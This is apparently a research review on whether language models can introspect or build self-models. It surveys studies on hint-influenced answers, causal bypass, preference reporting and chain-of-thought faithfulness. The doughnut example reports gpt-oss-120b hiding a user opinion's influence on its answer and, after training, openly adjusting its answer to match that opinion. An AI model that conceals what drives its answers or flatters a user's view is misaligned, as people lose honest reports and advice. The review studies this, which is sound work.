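Binder's hint result can't show whether a model has a self-advantage, because the self-trained GPT-4o did little better than guessing on questions of this kind. It therefore isn't a clear counterexample, even though multiple-choice answers are short. Song's result needs a different explanation, since those models hadn't been trained to describe themselves and weren't asked about their own probabilities. Binder's models also had little advantage before training.

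How Karvonen's team chose the test claims may also matter. They removed claims about behaviours without a clear cause, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit, because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict them. But a model should have the most private information about arbitrary choices like these. When the researchers restored the removed claims, the trained models slightly outscored Opus, mainly because of the claims with vague causes. On those, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.848 and Opus had 0.822. The self-versus-other comparison left out the removed claims, so it's unclear whether Llama would have gained as much as Qwen on them.

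The most direct test would be to give Li's hint questions to the predictors that Karvonen's team trained on each other's behaviour, once with the target's answer visible and once with it hidden. If the advantage comes from short answers, the target should outperform the other models when the answer is hidden, even though it has no advantage on the broader claims. If it doesn't, the difference between the studies more likely comes from how the two groups trained their models.

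## Does training give a model a self-model, or only a new way of answering?

Training seems mostly to teach a model to answer particular kinds of question about itself. Trained models usually do well on new examples of the question they practised, but much worse on a different question about the same behaviour. If training had given them a general picture of what their answers depend on, the skill should carry over more widely. The best evidence for a broader self-model comes from models that learned preferences and could later state them without being trained to do so.

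A *self-model* is a system's internal representation of what its outputs depend on, which it uses when it reports on itself. Researchers more often ask whether a model can *introspect*, and they disagree about what introspection requires.

### What counts as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give the least demanding definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They hold that a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they conclude that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

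They do accept a different case, in which Gemini estimated its own *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Gemini has no direct access to this setting, but a low temperature makes its text more predictable. When they asked for an estimate, Gemini noted that its replies had been consistent and accurate, and correctly answered that the temperature was low. The setting was causally linked to the estimate because it had influenced the text on which Gemini based its answer.

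*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to reading a thermometer. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly say that they have a fever, and the fever helped cause the answer, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore compare a model with any outsider who uses no more computation than the model does.

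They also tested the temperature case. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentence. But none did better than guessing, so this comparison had little chance of revealing an advantage in judging one's own temperature.

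Li's essay, which carries a 2024 date but discusses papers from late 2025, sets three conditions. The first is self-consistency, so a model that tends to follow users' suggestions should report that a suggestion influenced its diagnosis. The second is causality in both directions, so training the model to follow suggestions less should change what it reports, and training it to say that it ignores suggestions should make it ignore them. The third is privileged access, which the self-versus-other test measures. Researchers have done the least testing on whether changing a model's self-descriptions changes its behaviour.

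Lindsey's definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* has four criteria. A model's description of its state must be accurate, and the description must change if the state changes. The link between the state and the description must also be internal, which rules out the temperature case because Gemini was reading its own output. Finally, the model must register a fact about its state before putting it into words. A model pushed towards the word "love" might correctly say that it is thinking about love only because that word had become the most likely one, without having recognised anything about its state. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

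Lindsey also reserves "introspection" for a model's access to its present internal states. He prefers the term "self-modelling" when a model predicts how it would answer a hypothetical prompt, as in the experiments of Binder and colleagues. His term is broader than "self-model" as defined here, because a model could predict its answer by working it out, without representing what the answer depends on.

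### Four accounts of a successful explainer

Suppose a trained model correctly predicts that removing a hint would change its answer from B to A. It could have produced this prediction in at least four ways, which can occur together.

The explainer may have a behavioural prior, such as the information that the target follows hints on law questions. It may rely on shared representations, which let it interpret an activation from the target because its own activations have nearly the same form. It may reuse the computation behind its behaviour, working out its answer without the hint and reporting the result. Or it may have a self-model, which represents that the hint is driving its answer and which it can also use for other purposes.

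| Account | An outside explainer with the same training | The model's behaviour later changes | A new kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural prior | Does as well | Explanations go on describing the old behaviour | Fails, unless the learned pattern happens to answer it |
| Shared representations | Does well if its activations are similar or if researchers translate them | Explanations stay accurate while the activations keep nearly the same form | Works for questions about what an activation encodes |
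| Reused computation | Does worse if the target's answer is hidden and hard to guess | Explanations follow the new behaviour without new labels | Works if the model can get the reply by working out a short answer |
| Self-model | Does worse only if it cannot learn the same facts | Explanations follow if the self-model is tied to the behaviour, and otherwise go out of date | Works if the reply depends on the facts in the self-model |

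Comparing a model with an outside explainer can give evidence against a pure behavioural prior, but either result is compatible with a self-model. Changing the model's behaviour doesn't settle whether it has a self-model either. *Introspective Coupling* found that explanations followed the model's new behaviour, which we would expect if the model reuses the computation behind that behaviour to explain it. But we would see the same result if the model had a self-model that changed with its behaviour.

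New kinds of question are a more useful test. A model with a self-model of how it treats hints should be able to report whether removing a hint would change its answer, which line of the prompt mattered most, and how often it follows hints on law questions. A model that only works out its answer again can report the effect of removing the hint, but it has no direct way to find how often it follows hints, because that would take many runs on many questions.

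### Does the report depend on the state it describes?

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on what it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested for this by training models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of a single neuron in the MLP on a given word. Researchers can read the correct value directly from the network and also replace it with any other value.

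After ordinary fine-tuning, the reported values correlated strongly with the real ones on new text. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often did not change to match. Suppose a neuron normally has the value 2 on the word "hello", and the researchers set it to 7. A model that still reports 2 has probably learned to infer the usual value from the text or from other activations. Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. The reports matched the replaced values better for early-layer neurons at positions near the end of the text, with correlations as high as 0.86, but did no better than chance for late-layer neurons at earlier positions.

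The researchers then replaced values during training as well, and trained the model to report the replaced value. Their objective adds up three quantities:

$$\text{loss} = w\,E_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{replaced}} + \beta\,D$$

Here $E_{\text{natural}}$ is the error on natural values, $E_{\text{replaced}}$ is the error on replaced ones, and $w$ balances the two. $D$ is a penalty on drift like the one in *Introspective Coupling*, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With this training, the reports followed the replaced values much more closely. They also became more accurate on natural values, especially on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali after training on English.

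The new skill carried over to other positions in the text but not to neurons or layers that the model had not trained on, so the model had not gained general access to its own neurons. Another result suggests that training had built something new, not just drawn out an existing ability. When the researchers switched off the changes made by training while the model read the text, and switched them on only for the question, the model with ordinary fine-tuning still reported natural values accurately. But its reports no longer followed replaced values at all, even in early layers. The original model apparently didn't pass the neuron's value on in a form that the trained model could use to answer the question. Shenoy and colleagues, by contrast, found that their adapter mostly drew out information about habits that the model already had.

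Preferences are a more promising case. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with fictional characters on open Qwen3 models. They trained the models only on choices, such as which washing machine the Kafka character Gregor Samsa would prefer, and never on statements of how much each attribute mattered. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose long before it learned to describe its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted preferences, but the attribute weights it stated had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones it actually used. After 3,000 steps, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

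To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers built 32 pairs of models, training both models in each pair on the same new character. One started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late checkpoint. All 64 models chose well, but only those built on the late checkpoint described their choices accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to making choices and to describing them, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in the others.

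Some models may report their preferences more accurately because they store them in earlier layers. In both accurate and inaccurate reporters, the weights that mattered most for reporting were at layer 38. The weights that mattered most for choosing were also at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones, perhaps too late in the network for reporting to use them. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which forces it to store the preferences early, also made its reports much more accurate.

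These models stated a number for each of five attributes, which is closer to a self-model than working out one answer again, since a single simulated choice gives only A or B. But the preferences belong to a character. The model may have stored an ordinary fact, that Gregor Samsa dislikes noisy washing machines, and used it both to choose for him and to describe the choice. The report would then depend on the right information even though the model represented nothing about itself.

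The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so they can't show whether an individual model's report is grounded in its choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but has a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated mechanism.

### What happens with new kinds of question?

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict their behaviour. The target model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. A second language model, the simulator, reads this and predicts how the target would answer a changed version of the question. If the simulator is wrong, the target rewrites its reasoning until the simulator gets it right. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one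 less likely.

In one setting, the change was to remove a hint, such as the user's own opinion. The researchers scored the simulator with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that it correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly counts as influenced. Reasoning that always blamed the hint would score zero. Training raised the score by 35 points in their headline result, and by 31 to 48 points across four datasets.

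In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning and answered no, but did not admit that the opinion had affected its answer. After training, it reasoned that most people would disapprove, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The training discourages models from hiding the influence of a user's opinion, but not from following that opinion.

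In the other setting, a language model wrote more general variations, such as asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely, or asking the same question about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Here training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the target's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning. The gap between the two results is large, though they use different measures and Hase and Potts deliberately made the general questions hard by keeping only those where the simulator and the target disagreed about the correct answer. With a hint, the model has one obvious thing to admit, but the general questions require reasoning that shows how it would handle a different problem.

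The 2-point gain came from training on the general questions directly. Hase and Potts trained models separately on the two settings and saw no transfer between them. Training on some hints did transfer to new hints that also favoured an answer, raising the score of Qwen3-235B from 35% to 70%. But with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, its score rose only from 53% to 57%. If the model had learned to represent what influenced its answer, it should matter little whether a hint favoured an option or opposed it. Hase and Potts point out that language models have long had trouble with negation. That could explain the result, but it would leave open whether the model tracks influences in general.

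Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, produced a similar pattern. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, researchers inserted either random words or a user's opinion. They rewarded Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B for explanations that mentioned the insertion when it affected the answer and left it out when it did not. On a correlation measure where 0 means no relationship, scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of insertion and task used in training, and reached 0.691 on a new task. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was much weaker. After training on random adverbs, Llama improved somewhat on user opinions, but training on user opinions did not help with adverbs. Qwen showed no transfer either way. The researchers cannot explain the difference.

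Explanations carry over better when only the form of the answer changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found the word in each text whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer to text $x$, and $x_{-w}$ is $x$ with the word $w$ blanked out. If a model judges "I hate waking up early" to be negative, $w$ might be "hate". Models were then trained to name $w$, to copy the text with $w$ blanked out, or to replace $w$ with a word that would change the answer. An explanation passed if blanking out or replacing the word as it indicated changed the model's answer.

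Training on one of these styles often improved the others, so the models had learned more than a fixed form of words. The vocabulary supports this, since a model trained to name words in sentiment questions mostly named words such as "not" and "hate" there, but words such as "Iraq" and "Google" on news topics. Transfer to new classification tasks was smaller, and it was reliable only for naming words. For that style, training on sentiment raised the share of successful explanations by 7.2 points on a task about logical relations between sentences and by 4.4 points on news topics.

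There are two reasons for caution. First, all three styles require the same hard step of finding the decisive word, and any good reader could guess that "hate" matters in a sentiment question. Doi and colleagues did not test whether another model could find the words equally well. Second, many of the training explanations failed the researchers' own test. On the sentiment task, only 30% of the examples that named or blanked out a word and 44% of the rewritten sentences changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer.

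*Strangers to Themselves* gives the clearest evidence that the benefits of training can be limited to the form of question used in training. Training a model to report how often it does something in a given situation improved those reports, but not its predictions when it could see the particular items. Training it on single prompts improved its predictions about them, but not its reports about its general tendencies. We would expect this if the model predicts its behavior by reusing the computation that produces it, because working out one answer doesn't reveal a rate. A self-model of the tendency should have improved both.

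Models can also learn a task well without becoming able to say how they do it. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on several tasks to be done without writing any reasoning. In one, the prompt contains one table matching Greek letters to numbers and another matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model has to look up their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the result. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time, so the model has to discover that step and carry it out. Another task was a small board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares.

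As the models got better at the tasks, they generally did not get better at explaining them, and they often invented rules. In a related task that used addition, a model stated the rule correctly much of the time, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before training. Letting the models reason in writing about the board game didn't improve their explanations either. They learned to play, but gpt-oss-20b kept saying that it did not know the rules.

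These models had no training in explaining themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they couldn't learn to. The researchers also note that the models learned the tasks narrowly and that long training on chess made them worse at explaining anything about chess. But the results limit how far Atkinson's finding is likely to extend. Unlike a subtraction step hidden between two tables, a preference for quiet washing machines is easy to put into words and resembles many things people say about themselves.

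*Me, Myself, and π* found that one simpler kind of self-report did appear without specific training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words, then asked it what its first word would probably be. The model often gave the right word, although it had never seen such a question. But it could answer only with one of the 50 words used in training, so it may just have begun its reply as it had learned to.

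Li lists transfer between different kinds of explanation as an open problem. For example, researchers have yet to show that a model trained to describe its features can then predict the results of activation patching.

### Can a model have one without the other?

A self-advantage doesn't prove that a model has a self-model. Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires *second-order* computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. A model can work out an answer and report one of the answer's properties without second-order computation, even though it uses information that an outsider lacks.

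They compare this to computer programs. Any program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers at one layer grew unusually large could detect injected signals reliably without any model of its own processing. Fine-tuning could teach a language model a rule like this, which is why Singh and colleagues tested only models without such training.

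They acknowledge that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Other researchers think the evidence already points to more than a simple detector. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applied Lindsey's four criteria to models that had to say where in a text researchers had injected a signal, or that there was none. The researchers conclude that the models process information about their internal states and control whether that information reaches the answer. They call this metacognition in a functional sense. A learned detector with a learned threshold might do the same, so the disagreement is partly about how much a mechanism must do before it counts as self-representation.

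This distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to know why a model diagnosed acid reflux. They need a report that changes when the real cause changes and stays reliable when they word the question differently. A simple detector could meet the first requirement but probably not the second.

The lack of a self-advantage doesn't prove that a model has no self-model, either. Suppose Qwen represents the fact that it nearly always follows hints, and uses that fact when asked about its answers. Llama could learn the same fact about Qwen from the training examples and explain Qwen equally well. The self-versus-other test would then show no self-advantage, even though Qwen would have a self-model in the sense used here.

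*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access, because people know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. But much of what people know about themselves is also available to others. Someone who knows that they drive badly when tired may have learned it from experience, and their passengers may know it just as well. Comșa and Shanahan point to a family of theories on which people understand their own minds largely in the way they understand other people's, so that self-knowledge doesn't need to be private.

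In *Would this change your answer?*, training on many kinds of edit transferred to hints, but outside models predicted each target model as well as the target predicted itself. The scores would look the same whether Qwen had learned general facts about how language models respond to prompts or facts about itself that Llama could learn too.

To tell whether training gave a model a self-model or only a new way of answering, researchers would have to find a representation inside the trained model, such as one of how much a hint matters to its answer, and change it. They could then ask the model whether removing the hint would matter, which line of the prompt was decisive, and how often it follows hints. If all three replies changed in the same direction, the model would be using one representation of itself for all of them. If only the reply to the question it had trained on changed, the training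 would have taught it an answer to that question.
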